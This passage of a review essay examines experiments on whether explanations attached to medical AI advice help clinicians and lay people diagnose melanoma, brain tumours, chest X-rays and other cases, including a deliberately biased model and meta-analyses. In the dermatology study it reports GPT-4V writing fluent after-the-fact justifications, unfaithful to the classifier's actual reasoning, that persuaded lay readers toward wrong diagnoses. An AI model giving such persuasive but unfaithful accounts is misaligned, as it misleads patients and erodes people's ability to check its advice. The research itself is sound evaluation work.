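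The usual goal is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Measuring it requires knowing what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which the clinician's first judgement and the AI disagree into four outcomes:

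| First judgement | AI advice | Clinician keeps the first judgement | Clinician switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

These outcomes help explain a low *R*. Suppose the AI is wrong about 150 of 1,000 patients, and a doctor would have diagnosed 90 of the 150 correctly without it. After seeing plain advice, the doctor diagnoses 60 of the 150 correctly, so *R* is 0.40. Of the 90 patients the doctor gets wrong, the advice misled the doctor about 30. The doctor would have been wrong about the other 60 anyway, perhaps because their disease was hard to see. If explained advice lowers *R* to 0.30, the doctor diagnoses only 45 correctly, and the number of misled diagnoses rises from 30 to 45.

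### Missed diagnoses and false alarms

A missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy lower a classifier's accuracy by the same amount. Its accuracy can therefore rise slightly even if it misses more melanomas, provided it avoids a larger number of unnecessary biopsies. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, list the consequences of both kinds of error among the factors that determine whether a diagnostic tool is useful.

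In the example with 85% AI accuracy, explained advice led to 17 more correct decisions and 15 more mistakes per 1,000 patients, a rise in overall accuracy of 0.2 percentage points. If the 17 were all unnecessary biopsies avoided and the 15 were all missed melanomas, few doctors would want the explanation. If a missed melanoma counted as much as nine unnecessary biopsies, the 15 misses would equal 135 biopsies, against 17 avoided. If the explanation instead led doctors to find 17 more melanomas and do 15 more unnecessary biopsies, it would be well worth having. Overall accuracy would rise by the same amount in both cases, so a study has to report *A* and *R* separately for patients with and without the disease.

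## Experiments comparing explained advice with plain advice

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare explained advice with plain advice. Comparing explained advice with no AI measures the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation, and the prediction usually accounts for most of it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians distinguishing melanomas from moles had an average accuracy of 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with plain advice and 73.2% with explained advice. They had therefore gained 6.1 of the 7 points before they saw any explanation.

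The order of the conditions matters too. If every doctor uses plain advice first and explained advice second, the second score also reflects practice, any memory of the cases and the benefit of a second look. Researchers can have half the doctors start with explained advice, which is called counterbalancing, or randomly assign each doctor to only one kind of advice. With random assignment, one group may have better doctors by chance, especially if the groups are small.

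### Melanoma: two studies by one group

A team led from the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg ran the 2024 study and a follow-up. Their classifier detects features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. The explanation names these features and outlines them on the image, so it gives a dermatologist more to check than a heatmap does.

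In the 2024 study, 116 clinicians judged about 15 images each with plain advice and later judged the same images with explained advice. Their accuracy rose by 0.9 points with explanations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). Accuracy rose for 52 clinicians, fell for 34 and stayed the same for 30. The clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12%, and their trust in the classifier rose by 18%. They also agreed with the classifier slightly more often. When it was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, though this increase could be due to chance.

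Only the explained phase showed clinicians whether the classifier was certain of its prediction, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the certainty rating. The clinicians don't seem to have used the rating to decide how much to trust the advice. Their average trust was 6.95 out of 10 for confident predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) reported a clearer gain. They gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each, half of them melanomas, with plain advice. At least two weeks later, the dermatologists judged the same images in the same order with explained advice, without knowing that the images were repeated. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists,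 fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Each image counts for 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was less than half an image per dermatologist.

The team tracked the dermatologists' eye movements, using webcams for about two-thirds of them and a dedicated device for the other 25. Accuracy rose by 3.2 points in the webcam group and 2.3 points in the device group. The device group's gain was not significant (p = 0.31), but it was similar in size, and 25 people are too few to establish an effect this small.

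Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons for the better result. Their new classifier had a balanced accuracy of 86.5%, up from 81%. It showed only the explanation it was most confident in, whereas the earlier version showed all of them. The dermatologists also no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image. These reasons are plausible, but the difference between the two results may be due to chance. The gains differ by 1.9 points, and the margin of error on that difference, estimated from the published p-values, is nearly 3 points. Among clinicians whose accuracy changed, 60% improved in the first study and 63% in the second.

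In both studies, plain advice always came before explained advice. Chanda and colleagues argue that memory is unlikely to have mattered much, because radiologists are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. But either practice or more care on the second attempt could plausibly have raised scores by half an image in 16. The team acknowledges that changes in diligence between the phases could have affected the scores.

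The dermatologists may also have improved just by following the classifier more often, an effect that Schoeffer and colleagues describe. In the 753 readings in the eye-tracking analysis, their agreement with the classifier rose from 85.5% to 87.4%. The classifier was more accurate on its test images than the dermatologists were with plain advice.

### Brain tumours: three answers for each scan

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, on 25 brain scans. Each scan showed a glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the neurosurgeons judged whether it was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade. They answered first on their own, again after seeing the classifier's prediction, and a third time after seeing a heatmap meant to explain the prediction. Their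 average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with plain advice and 88.5% with explained advice. The difference between plain and explained advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). The classifier's own accuracy on these scans was 88%.

The published decision counts also show how often the neurosurgeons were right when the classifier was right and when it was wrong:

| | No AI | Plain advice | Explained advice |
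|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right (670 decisions) | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Classifier wrong (89 decisions) | 56.2% | 47.2% | 48.3% |

Plain advice helped when it was right and did harm when it was wrong, and the heatmap hardly changed either effect. The heatmap changed only 13 of 759 decisions, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse, whereas the prediction had changed 44.

Jin and colleagues compared 16 heatmap methods and picked SmoothGrad because it reflected the classifier's computation most faithfully. They think it still didn't help the neurosurgeons recognise wrong predictions because a map of locations doesn't name a clinical feature or give a reason. Before showing each map, the team asked the neurosurgeons whether they wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. The neurosurgeons were more likely to say yes when they disagreed with the classifier.

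The design may have made the heatmap look less useful than it is. The neurosurgeons had already answered twice before they saw it, and people often stick to an answer they have given. A heatmap shown together with the prediction might have changed more decisions. The team also chose the sample size to detect the difference between AI and no AI, and a pilot study suggested that 13 participants would be enough for that. The difference between plain and explained advice was much smaller, so detecting it would have required a larger study.

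### Genetic syndromes, insulin doses and breast ultrasound

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, avoided the order problem by assigning 31 medical geneticists to separate groups. Everyone judged 18 photographs of children's faces twice, once without help and once with AI, choosing between five genetic syndromes and "unaffected". With AI, 18 of the geneticists saw only the predicted probabilities, and the other 13 also saw a heatmap and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

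The geneticists' accuracy rose by 5.6 points with plain advice and 3.1 points with explained advice. The groups were small, so the true effect of the explanation could be anywhere from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 7. The researchers had deliberately included six photographs that the classifier got wrong. On those, accuracy fell by about 21 points in both groups, so the explanations did not visibly protect against wrong advice. They may have made the geneticists more cautious, since confidence fell further in the explained group when the classifier was wrong. On average, the geneticists rated the heatmaps unhelpful.

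*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested insulin dosing advice based on health records. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases in three rounds at least a week apart, always in the same order. The explanation listed the ten items that had most influenced the recommended dose, such as earlier glucose readings. The clinicians' doses differed from those chosen by a panel of three specialists by an average of 1.14 units without advice, 1.01 with plain advice and 0.89 with explained advice.

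The paper reports that explained advice significantly improved the accuracy of the four junior clinicians compared with no AI. But across all eight clinicians, the difference between explained and plain advice was about an eighth of a unit, which was not significant, and the fixed order could have contributed to it. The outcome was closeness to expert opinion, not control of patients' blood sugar. Specialists had adjusted the explanation method until its output matched medical knowledge, so it may have been particularly good at steering clinicians towards a specialist's answer.

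He and colleagues also ran a small test in which they secretly replaced the explanations for ten cases with scrambled ones. The benefit shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially among junior clinicians. The clinicians were therefore paying attention to the explanations but didn't reliably notice that the scrambled ones made no sense. However, the measure of benefit combines accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much worse the doses became.

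In one experiment, clinicians were less accurate when AI advice came with more explanation. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. They judged ten images in each of five conditions: no AI, plain advice, advice with a probability for each diagnosis, advice with probabilities and the tumour's location marked, and a version that also marked high and low confidence in the location separately. Accuracy was about 74% with plain advice, and adding probabilities made no difference. Marking the location lowered accuracy by 7.3 points (p = 0.005), and the most detailed version lowered it by 6.8 points (p = 0.009). Clinicians also took longer with the most detailed version and found it harder to understand.

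Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that designers should be cautious about adding explanations. But every clinician saw the conditions in the same order, so those with the most explanation came last, when people were most likely to be tired. With only ten images per condition, a 7-point drop is less than one image per clinician. Practice should have raised scores, so the drop counts against the idea that more explanation always helps, but it isn't strong evidence that marking a tumour's location causes mistakes.

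Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) found that explanations slightly reduced clinicians' average error in estimating the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images, to 14.3 days. The improvement over plain advice was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations.

### Accepting advice and being right

Some experiments measure whether clinicians accept the advice, which is different from accuracy. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians made decisions about blood products for patients awaiting surgery. They saw the AI's result alone, with a SHAP plot of how much each patient characteristic contributed, or with both the plot and an explanation in clinical terms. The counterbalanced order makes this one of the better designs. Acceptance was highest with the clinical explanation.

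The researchers measured acceptance as the weight of advice, which is

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a doctor first plans to order 2 units of blood, the AI recommends 6 and the doctor settles on 5. The weight is (5 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 0.75, whether the patient needed 6 units or 2. Among senior doctors, the average weight was 0.34 with the result alone, 0.57 with the SHAP plot and 0.73 with the clinical explanation. The study is good evidence that doctors find an explanation in medical language more persuasive than a plot, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions.

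Explanations don't always increase acceptance either. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) describes an experiment by Pálfi and colleagues with British general practitioners and an algorithm that estimates cancer risk. A chart showing how much each factor contributed to the estimate did not increase the doctors' trust in the algorithm or their use of it.

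Clinicians' opinions of an explanation may not indicate whether it influenced them. Nicolson and colleagues cite work by Nagendran and colleagues, who found no correlation between how useful clinicians said an explanation was and how much it affected them.

### Language-model explanations in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the largest gain in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short written description and one or two scans. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed. Each of the four groups had 23 to 30 members.

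| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with brief reasons | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The paper's headline figure is the 12.2-point gain with step-by-step reasoning. The gain was 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.040), or about one and a half cases out of 20, compared with the bare diagnosis, the closest thing here to plain advice. The true difference could be close to zero or about twice as large.

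But the groups didn't receive the same diagnoses, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15, which could have added up to 5 percentage points to the radiologists' accuracy. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct (p = 0.016). In the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, accuracy was 94% with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with the bare diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this check leaves out the cases where AI support made the most difference. It also uses fewer cases, so it could easily miss a real effect.

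They attribute the gain to radiologists judging the advice better when they can follow the reasoning. The figures for wrong advice support this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time with the bare diagnosis, depending on whether the brief rationale was correct, so step-by-step reasoning didn't noticeably help them reject wrong advice compared with the bare diagnosis. They followed correct advice somewhat more often with step-by-step reasoning, at 91% to 94% compared with 81% to 90%.

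These percentages are rough, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases with step-by-step reasoning and five with the bare diagnosis, and they weren't all the same cases. The radiologists also didn't answer first without help, so some who gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 might have chosen it anyway.

When the advice was wrong, results were worst with the ranked list, although listing several possible diagnoses is standard medical practice. The team suggests that radiologists may treat the five listed options as complete and stop considering others. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

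The result may not apply to image classifiers. The written descriptions often stated what the scans showed, so GPT-4 could reason about findings in words, whereas a classifier whose only input is an X-ray has no such text to use.

### The results together

The next table converts the differences in accuracy into cases per clinician. It leaves out the studies that measured acceptance and those that measured the size of errors (the insulin and pregnancy studies).

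| Task | Explanation | Cases per clinician | Extra correct cases with explained advice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | Named and outlined features | About 15 | +0.1 | 0.34 |
| Melanoma, 2025 | Named and outlined features | 16 | +0.4 | 0.013 |
| Brain tumour grade | Heatmap | 25 | +0.2 | 0.35 |
| Genetic syndromes | Heatmap and region scores | 18 | −0.5 | Not significant |
| Breast ultrasound | Tumour location | 10 | −0.7 | 0.005 |
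| Radiology cases | Step-by-step text | 20 | +1.4 | 0.040 |

Explained advice has not reliably made clinicians more accurate than plain advice. The three significant results could instead be due to the fixed order in the melanoma and ultrasound studies and the more accurate diagnoses in the radiology study. Most of the studies with non-significant results were too small to detect a gain of one or two points, so those results don't prove that explanations have no effect.

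The kind of explanation may matter, since explanations that only showed a location brought little or no benefit, while those that named medical features or gave reasons did somewhat better. This fits the neurosurgeons' complaint about heatmaps and the argument by Cinà and colleagues that explanations help when they give a doctor something specific to check. However, the studies also differed in tasks, classifiers and participants, and none compared a heatmap with named features for the same prediction.

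In most of these experiments, the AI was also more accurate than clinicians working alone, so explanations could have raised clinicians' scores just by making them follow the AI more often. The syndrome study made this less likely by using photographs of which every third one was misclassified. In that study, the group with explanations gained slightly less than the group without them.

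## Experiments in which the AI was sometimes wrong

The main safety argument for explaining an AI's advice is that clinicians who see faulty reasoning can reject a wrong prediction. Many experiments include too little wrong advice to test this, and some include none.

### Hospital clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran the most direct test with clinicians. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive AI advice with explanations and 231 to receive AI advice without them. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

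Each case described a patient in hospital with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For two patients without AI and six with it, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. A standard model supplied the predictions for three of the six, and a model with a deliberate, systematic bias supplied the other three. The explanations were image-based, like common heatmaps.

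Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. Their accuracy with AI was:

| | Plain advice | Explained advice |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

When the models gave advice without explanations, the harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the standard model. Explanations reduced this harm by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, or about a fifth, but the reduction was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). They may have removed more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse.

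Suppose a hospital's software behaves like the standard model for some patients and like the biased one for the rest. On these figures, plain advice is better than no AI only if the software behaves like the standard model for more than 80% of patients. For explained advice, the threshold is 67%. This apparently large gain in safety depends on two small differences that could both be due to chance.

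In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour gives a reason for the disappointing result. A clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. That is a lot to ask of someone who sees three predictions from a biased model mixed with three from a sound one. McKnight's Senior Living reports the team's conclusion that clinicians may not be able to serve as a "backstop against flawed AI".

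### Chest X-rays: boxes, examples and expertise

Explanations can look very good in an experiment where all the advice is correct. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave physicians chest X-rays with a correct diagnosis and varied whether the advice came with marks on the image. According to Veterinary View Box's *The impact of explainable AI on non-expert x-ray interpreters*, 106 of the 223 participants were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Physicians were more accurate with the marks, and the benefit was among those who weren't radiologists.

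However, the result would have been the same if the marks had simply made these doctors follow all advice. In AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, Gaube and colleagues call for research on how to present explanations without encouraging blind reliance when the software is wrong.

An American team then ran an experiment that did include wrong advice. Each of the 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight chest X-rays with advice that was right for six and wrong for two. One group saw boxes around the parts of the X-ray that supposedly supported the diagnosis (a local explanation). The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease beside the patient's own (an example-based explanation, which the team called global). Radiologists, rather than a real classifier, had prepared the advice and both kinds of explanation, so these were probably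 better than a real system's.

| | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% of 583 diagnoses correct | 85.3% of 723 |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% of 191 | 26.1% of 238 |

The boxes were clearly better than the examples when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the examples did 2.5 points better, but the margin of error was at least 8 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If the estimates are accurate, the boxes give higher overall accuracy than the examples for any AI that is right more than 25% of the time.

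More worrying, physicians did badly with wrong advice of either kind. For one X-ray, which showed a dislocated joint between the collarbone and the breastbone, all 75 diagnoses made with correct advice and boxes were right, compared with 3 of 23 made with wrong advice and boxes. But nobody recorded what the physicians would have answered without help, so the experiment can't show how many of them the advice misled. It also had no group that received advice without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation is better than none.

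Physicians who saw boxes spent about four seconds less on the advice, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers combined speed and agreement into a measure they describe as reliance without verification, which was also higher with boxes for both right and wrong advice. Boxes are quick to take in, which saves time but may also leave physicians less time to question the advice.

How useful the explanation was depended on both the user's expertise and the confidence level the software displayed. That level was a random number between 65% and 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the advice was right, boxes did better than examples for non-radiologists only if the displayed confidence was high, and for radiologists only if it was low. The researchers suggest that non-specialists find boxes shown with high confidence especially persuasive, and that specialists are especially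 sceptical of examples shown with low confidence.

Radiologists distinguished better than other physicians between right and wrong advice when they rated its usefulness. On a scale from −4 to 4, their ratings of right and wrong advice differed by 1.2 points, compared with 0.4 for the other physicians. A lower rating doesn't prove that they rejected the wrong advice.

### Lay people and written explanations

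In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a December 2025 preprint, Xu, Hu and colleagues compared several explanations with plain advice in 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The figures below are from the preprint.

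Each participant saw one of four kinds of output:

- the prediction with a confidence score, which is plain advice;
- the same with a heatmap;
- the same with three similar images that had the predicted diagnosis;
- the same with a short written explanation from GPT-4V, a model from OpenAI that accepts images.

The team told GPT-4V what the classifier had predicted, right or wrong, and asked it to give reasons. The written explanation therefore couldn't change the diagnosis, whereas it had in the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's reasoning, so it wrote a justification after the fact, which could be plausible without being faithful to that reasoning.

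The lay participants first learned the standard warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The team chose the photographs so that the classifier was right about 10 and wrong about 2 for every participant, an accuracy of 83.3%. Half the participants answered on their own first and again after seeing the AI's output, and the other half saw the output from the start. Among those who answered first, accuracy changed by this many percentage points after they saw the AI's output:

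| Output | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation made right advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful, and the written one did so most. Compared with plain advice, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost another 6.5 when it was wrong. Weighting these by how often the AI was right and wrong gives the net advantage:

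0.833 × 4.8 − 0.167 × 6.5 = 2.9 points.

The advantage disappears when the AI's accuracy falls to 6.5/(6.5 + 4.8), or 57.5%. This break-even point is very uncertain because the 2.9-point advantage wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was significant separately. There is stronger evidence that the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was wider with written explanations than with plain advice, by 11.3 points (p = 0.032).

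The break-even point between plain advice and advice with a written explanation also leaves out the option of using no AI. On the same figures, plain advice is worse than no AI if the AI's accuracy is below about 63%, and advice with a written explanation is worse than no AI below about 61%. The written explanation is therefore worse than plain advice only when the AI is so inaccurate that people would do better to ignore it. If overall accuracy were all that mattered, these results would slightly favour the written explanation for any AI worth using.

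But a missed melanoma matters more than a false alarm. Averaged over the four outputs, AI raised lay people's accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles and by only 0.5 on melanomas, so almost all the benefit was fewer false alarms. These figures don't show whether the extra errors with written explanations were mostly false alarms or missed melanomas. Someone wrongly persuaded that a melanoma is harmless may not see a doctor, so I would want to know which errors increased before recommending written explanations to the public.

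One case helps explain why the written explanation was so convincing. The classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V justified this by pointing out that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry was one of the signs participants had just learned, and the team had told GPT-4V to base its explanations on those signs. The mole was somewhat irregular, so a reader could check the claim, find it roughly true and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

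Participants also didn't discount poor explanations. Three dermatologists had rated every explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, low-quality written explanations raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points more than low-quality heatmaps or similar images did. Xu and colleagues think a fluent account is easy to accept because the reader doesn't have to interpret a heatmap or compare pictures. They add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have produced an unusually confident tone. They used a version from March 2024, and a newer model that can indicate uncertainty might have a different effect.

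### Were the physicians really resistant to wrong advice?

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw 12 photographs of skin diseases, with 34 conditions in the pool, and typed in up to three diagnoses for each, the most likely first. The expected accuracy of the AI was 79.2%. On their own, the physicians put the right disease first for 11.5% of the photographs. AI raised this by 21.5 points on average, and plain advice helped most:

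| Output | Change in the physicians' accuracy, all photographs |
|---|---|
| Plain advice | +25.8 points |
| Heatmap | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +21.0 |
| Written explanation | +17.7 |

Physicians did 8.1 points worse with the written explanation than with plain advice, a difference that was not significant (95% confidence interval, 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better). The result gives some reason to doubt that written explanations help physicians much, but it doesn't show that they do harm.

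When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by no more than about 2 points, whichever output they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that physicians relied on their own training and resisted the AI's errors. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, similarly reports that clinicians caught the mistakes.

I don't think the accuracy figures support that conclusion, because the physicians scored only 11.5% on their own, so wrong advice couldn't lower their accuracy by more than 11.5 points. The smallest loss among lay people was 14.6 points. If half the physicians answered first, they saw about 190 photographs with wrong advice. At 11.5%, they would have got about 22 of these right on their own, or five or six for each of the four outputs, which is too few to detect a difference between explanations.

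The task format adds to the problem. Lay people chose between two answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer from the AI was left with the right one. Physicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis still had to find the right disease among dozens. A physician who copied the AI's mistake and one who recognized it but then guessed wrong would both score zero. To tell them apart, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

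Xu and colleagues have other evidence that experience protects people. They gave the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The team called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (p = 0.037), and 7.3 percentage points lower among those who knew more about skin disease (p = 0.005).

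This comparison is fairer because both groups did the same task, but the definition of deference depends on ability as well as reliance on the AI. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of getting both photographs with wrong advice wrong, and so would usually count as deferential. More knowledgeable people would count as deferential less often, even if they were no better at resisting bad advice, because they would more often get at least one right. The same flaw affects another of the team's findings, that deferential lay people had been less accurate from the start (65.8% compared with 72.5%).

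The written explanations did seem to help physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and whether they were right was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI (p = 0.018). Doctors who know when they are unsure can order a test or ask a colleague. Among lay people, written explanations weakened this relationship when the AI was wrong.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

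People who see the AI's answer before forming their own may anchor on it, meaning they start from that answer and don't adjust enough. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing participants who answered before seeing the AI's output with participants who saw it from the start. To equalise effort, the team then hid the output from the second group and had them answer again.

The order made no clear difference to final accuracy. Lay people who saw the AI first did 0.5 points better and physicians 2.0 points worse, but neither difference was close to significant. Seeing the AI first seemed to increase deference. The deferential share of lay people rose by an average of 8.4 points, though this was not significant after adjusting for their backgrounds. Among physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with written explanations. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in the physicians'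 resistance, but each of the eight combinations of output and order had only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point rise amounts to three or four people.

Final accuracy hardly differed, so Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The advice may still be sensible, because it requires little more than the time to write down an answer, and a hospital could use the record to see when the AI changed a doctor's mind. Committing first could also make doctors slower to accept a correction, which may be why the heatmap changed so few of the neurosurgeons' answers about brain tumours.

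### Who is protected, and by what

The next table shows how much each explanation changed accuracy compared with advice without an explanation. For the hospital clinicians, the columns compare the standard and biased models. This only roughly matches a comparison of right and wrong advice, since a biased model can still be right about some diagnoses.

| People | Explanation | Change when AI right | Change when AI wrong |
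|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons | Heatmap | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Hospital clinicians | Image-based | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Lay people | Heatmap | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| Lay people | Similar images | +2.3 | −2.4 |
| Lay people | Written | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Primary care physicians | Heatmap | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| Primary care physicians | Similar images | −4.8 | +3.9 |
| Primary care physicians | Written | −10.0 | +2.8 |

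The last column contains little evidence that explanations help people catch bad advice. The gains in it are small, and those for primary care physicians rest on a handful of correct answers. Heatmaps and other image-based explanations seem to have little effect, good or bad. Written explanations have larger effects, but who benefits varies between experiments. They helped radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, although those radiologists also received slightly better diagnoses. They helped primary care physicians least. In another experiment, which compared written explanations, saliency maps and the two together, written explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding a saliency map reduced it.

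Medical training alone does not reliably protect against AI errors. The hospital clinicians lost 11 points when they used a biased model in a field they work in every day, and the geneticists who judged children's faces also did much worse when the classifier was wrong. According to Zewe, Xu explains the physicians' apparent resistance by saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, and it would explain why written explanations affect lay people so strongly. But it implies that doctors are protected only when they have a right or nearly right diagnosis in mind, and the physicians in this experiment rarely did.

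## Pooled results, surveys and evidence from clinical use

Most of the experiments with clinicians were too small to detect a gain of one or two percentage points. A meta-analysis can help by combining many experiments into a single estimate. The largest recent one on AI advice with explanations, from the University of Bamberg, found that explanations add very little to the benefit people get from the AI's prediction. However, hardly any of its experiments were medical.

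### What the explanation adds to the prediction

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants made decisions that had a right answer, such as whether a mushroom was edible, a hotel review was fake or a borrower would repay a loan. Haag left out experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, because practice with one could affect their results with the next.

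To put such different tasks on one scale, Haag converted each result to a standardised mean difference:

(mean accuracy with explained advice − mean accuracy in the comparison group) / standard deviation of accuracy.

The pooled effect is an average of these differences that gives more weight to more precise results. The table compares Haag's estimates with those in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022). The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

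| | Haag | Schemmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 27 | 9 |
| Explained advice against no AI | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) |
| Participants in that comparison | 4,589 | 5,083 |
| Explained advice against plain advice | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Participants in that comparison | 7,706 | 999 |

If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, Haag's estimates mean that AI advice with an explanation raises accuracy by 5.2 points compared with no AI, but by only 0.9 points compared with advice without one. A gain of 0.9 points is about one more correct decision in every 110. The two comparisons use partly different studies, so subtracting one estimate from the other wouldn't give the exact effect of the prediction alone, but the prediction clearly accounts for most of the benefit.

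The two meta-analyses agree closely on what explanations add, but only Haag's estimate is statistically significant, mainly because it includes nearly eight times as many participants. Eight of the nine articles in the older analysis are also in the newer one, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The analyses also distinguish plain from explained advice differently, since Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as an explanation, while Haag counted it as part of plain advice.

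An average can hide large differences between experiments. The usual measure of these is I², the share of the variation in results that chance is unlikely to explain:

I² = (Q − df) / Q.

Q is the weighted sum of squared distances between the individual results and the pooled effect, and df is the number of results minus one, which is roughly the value Q would have if the results differed only by chance. In the comparison of explained advice with plain advice, Q was 133.48 with 68 results, so I² was (133.48 − 67)/133.48, or 50%. When Haag removed five outlying results, I² fell to 15% and the pooled effect hardly changed, at 0.10. Most of the experiments are therefore consistent with a small gain, but a few had quite different results.

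Schemmer and colleagues also calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. For advice with explanations compared with advice alone, the interval ran from −0.59 to 0.74. A hospital couldn't tell from these data whether adding explanations to its own software would help or harm.

### Larger gains in weaker studies

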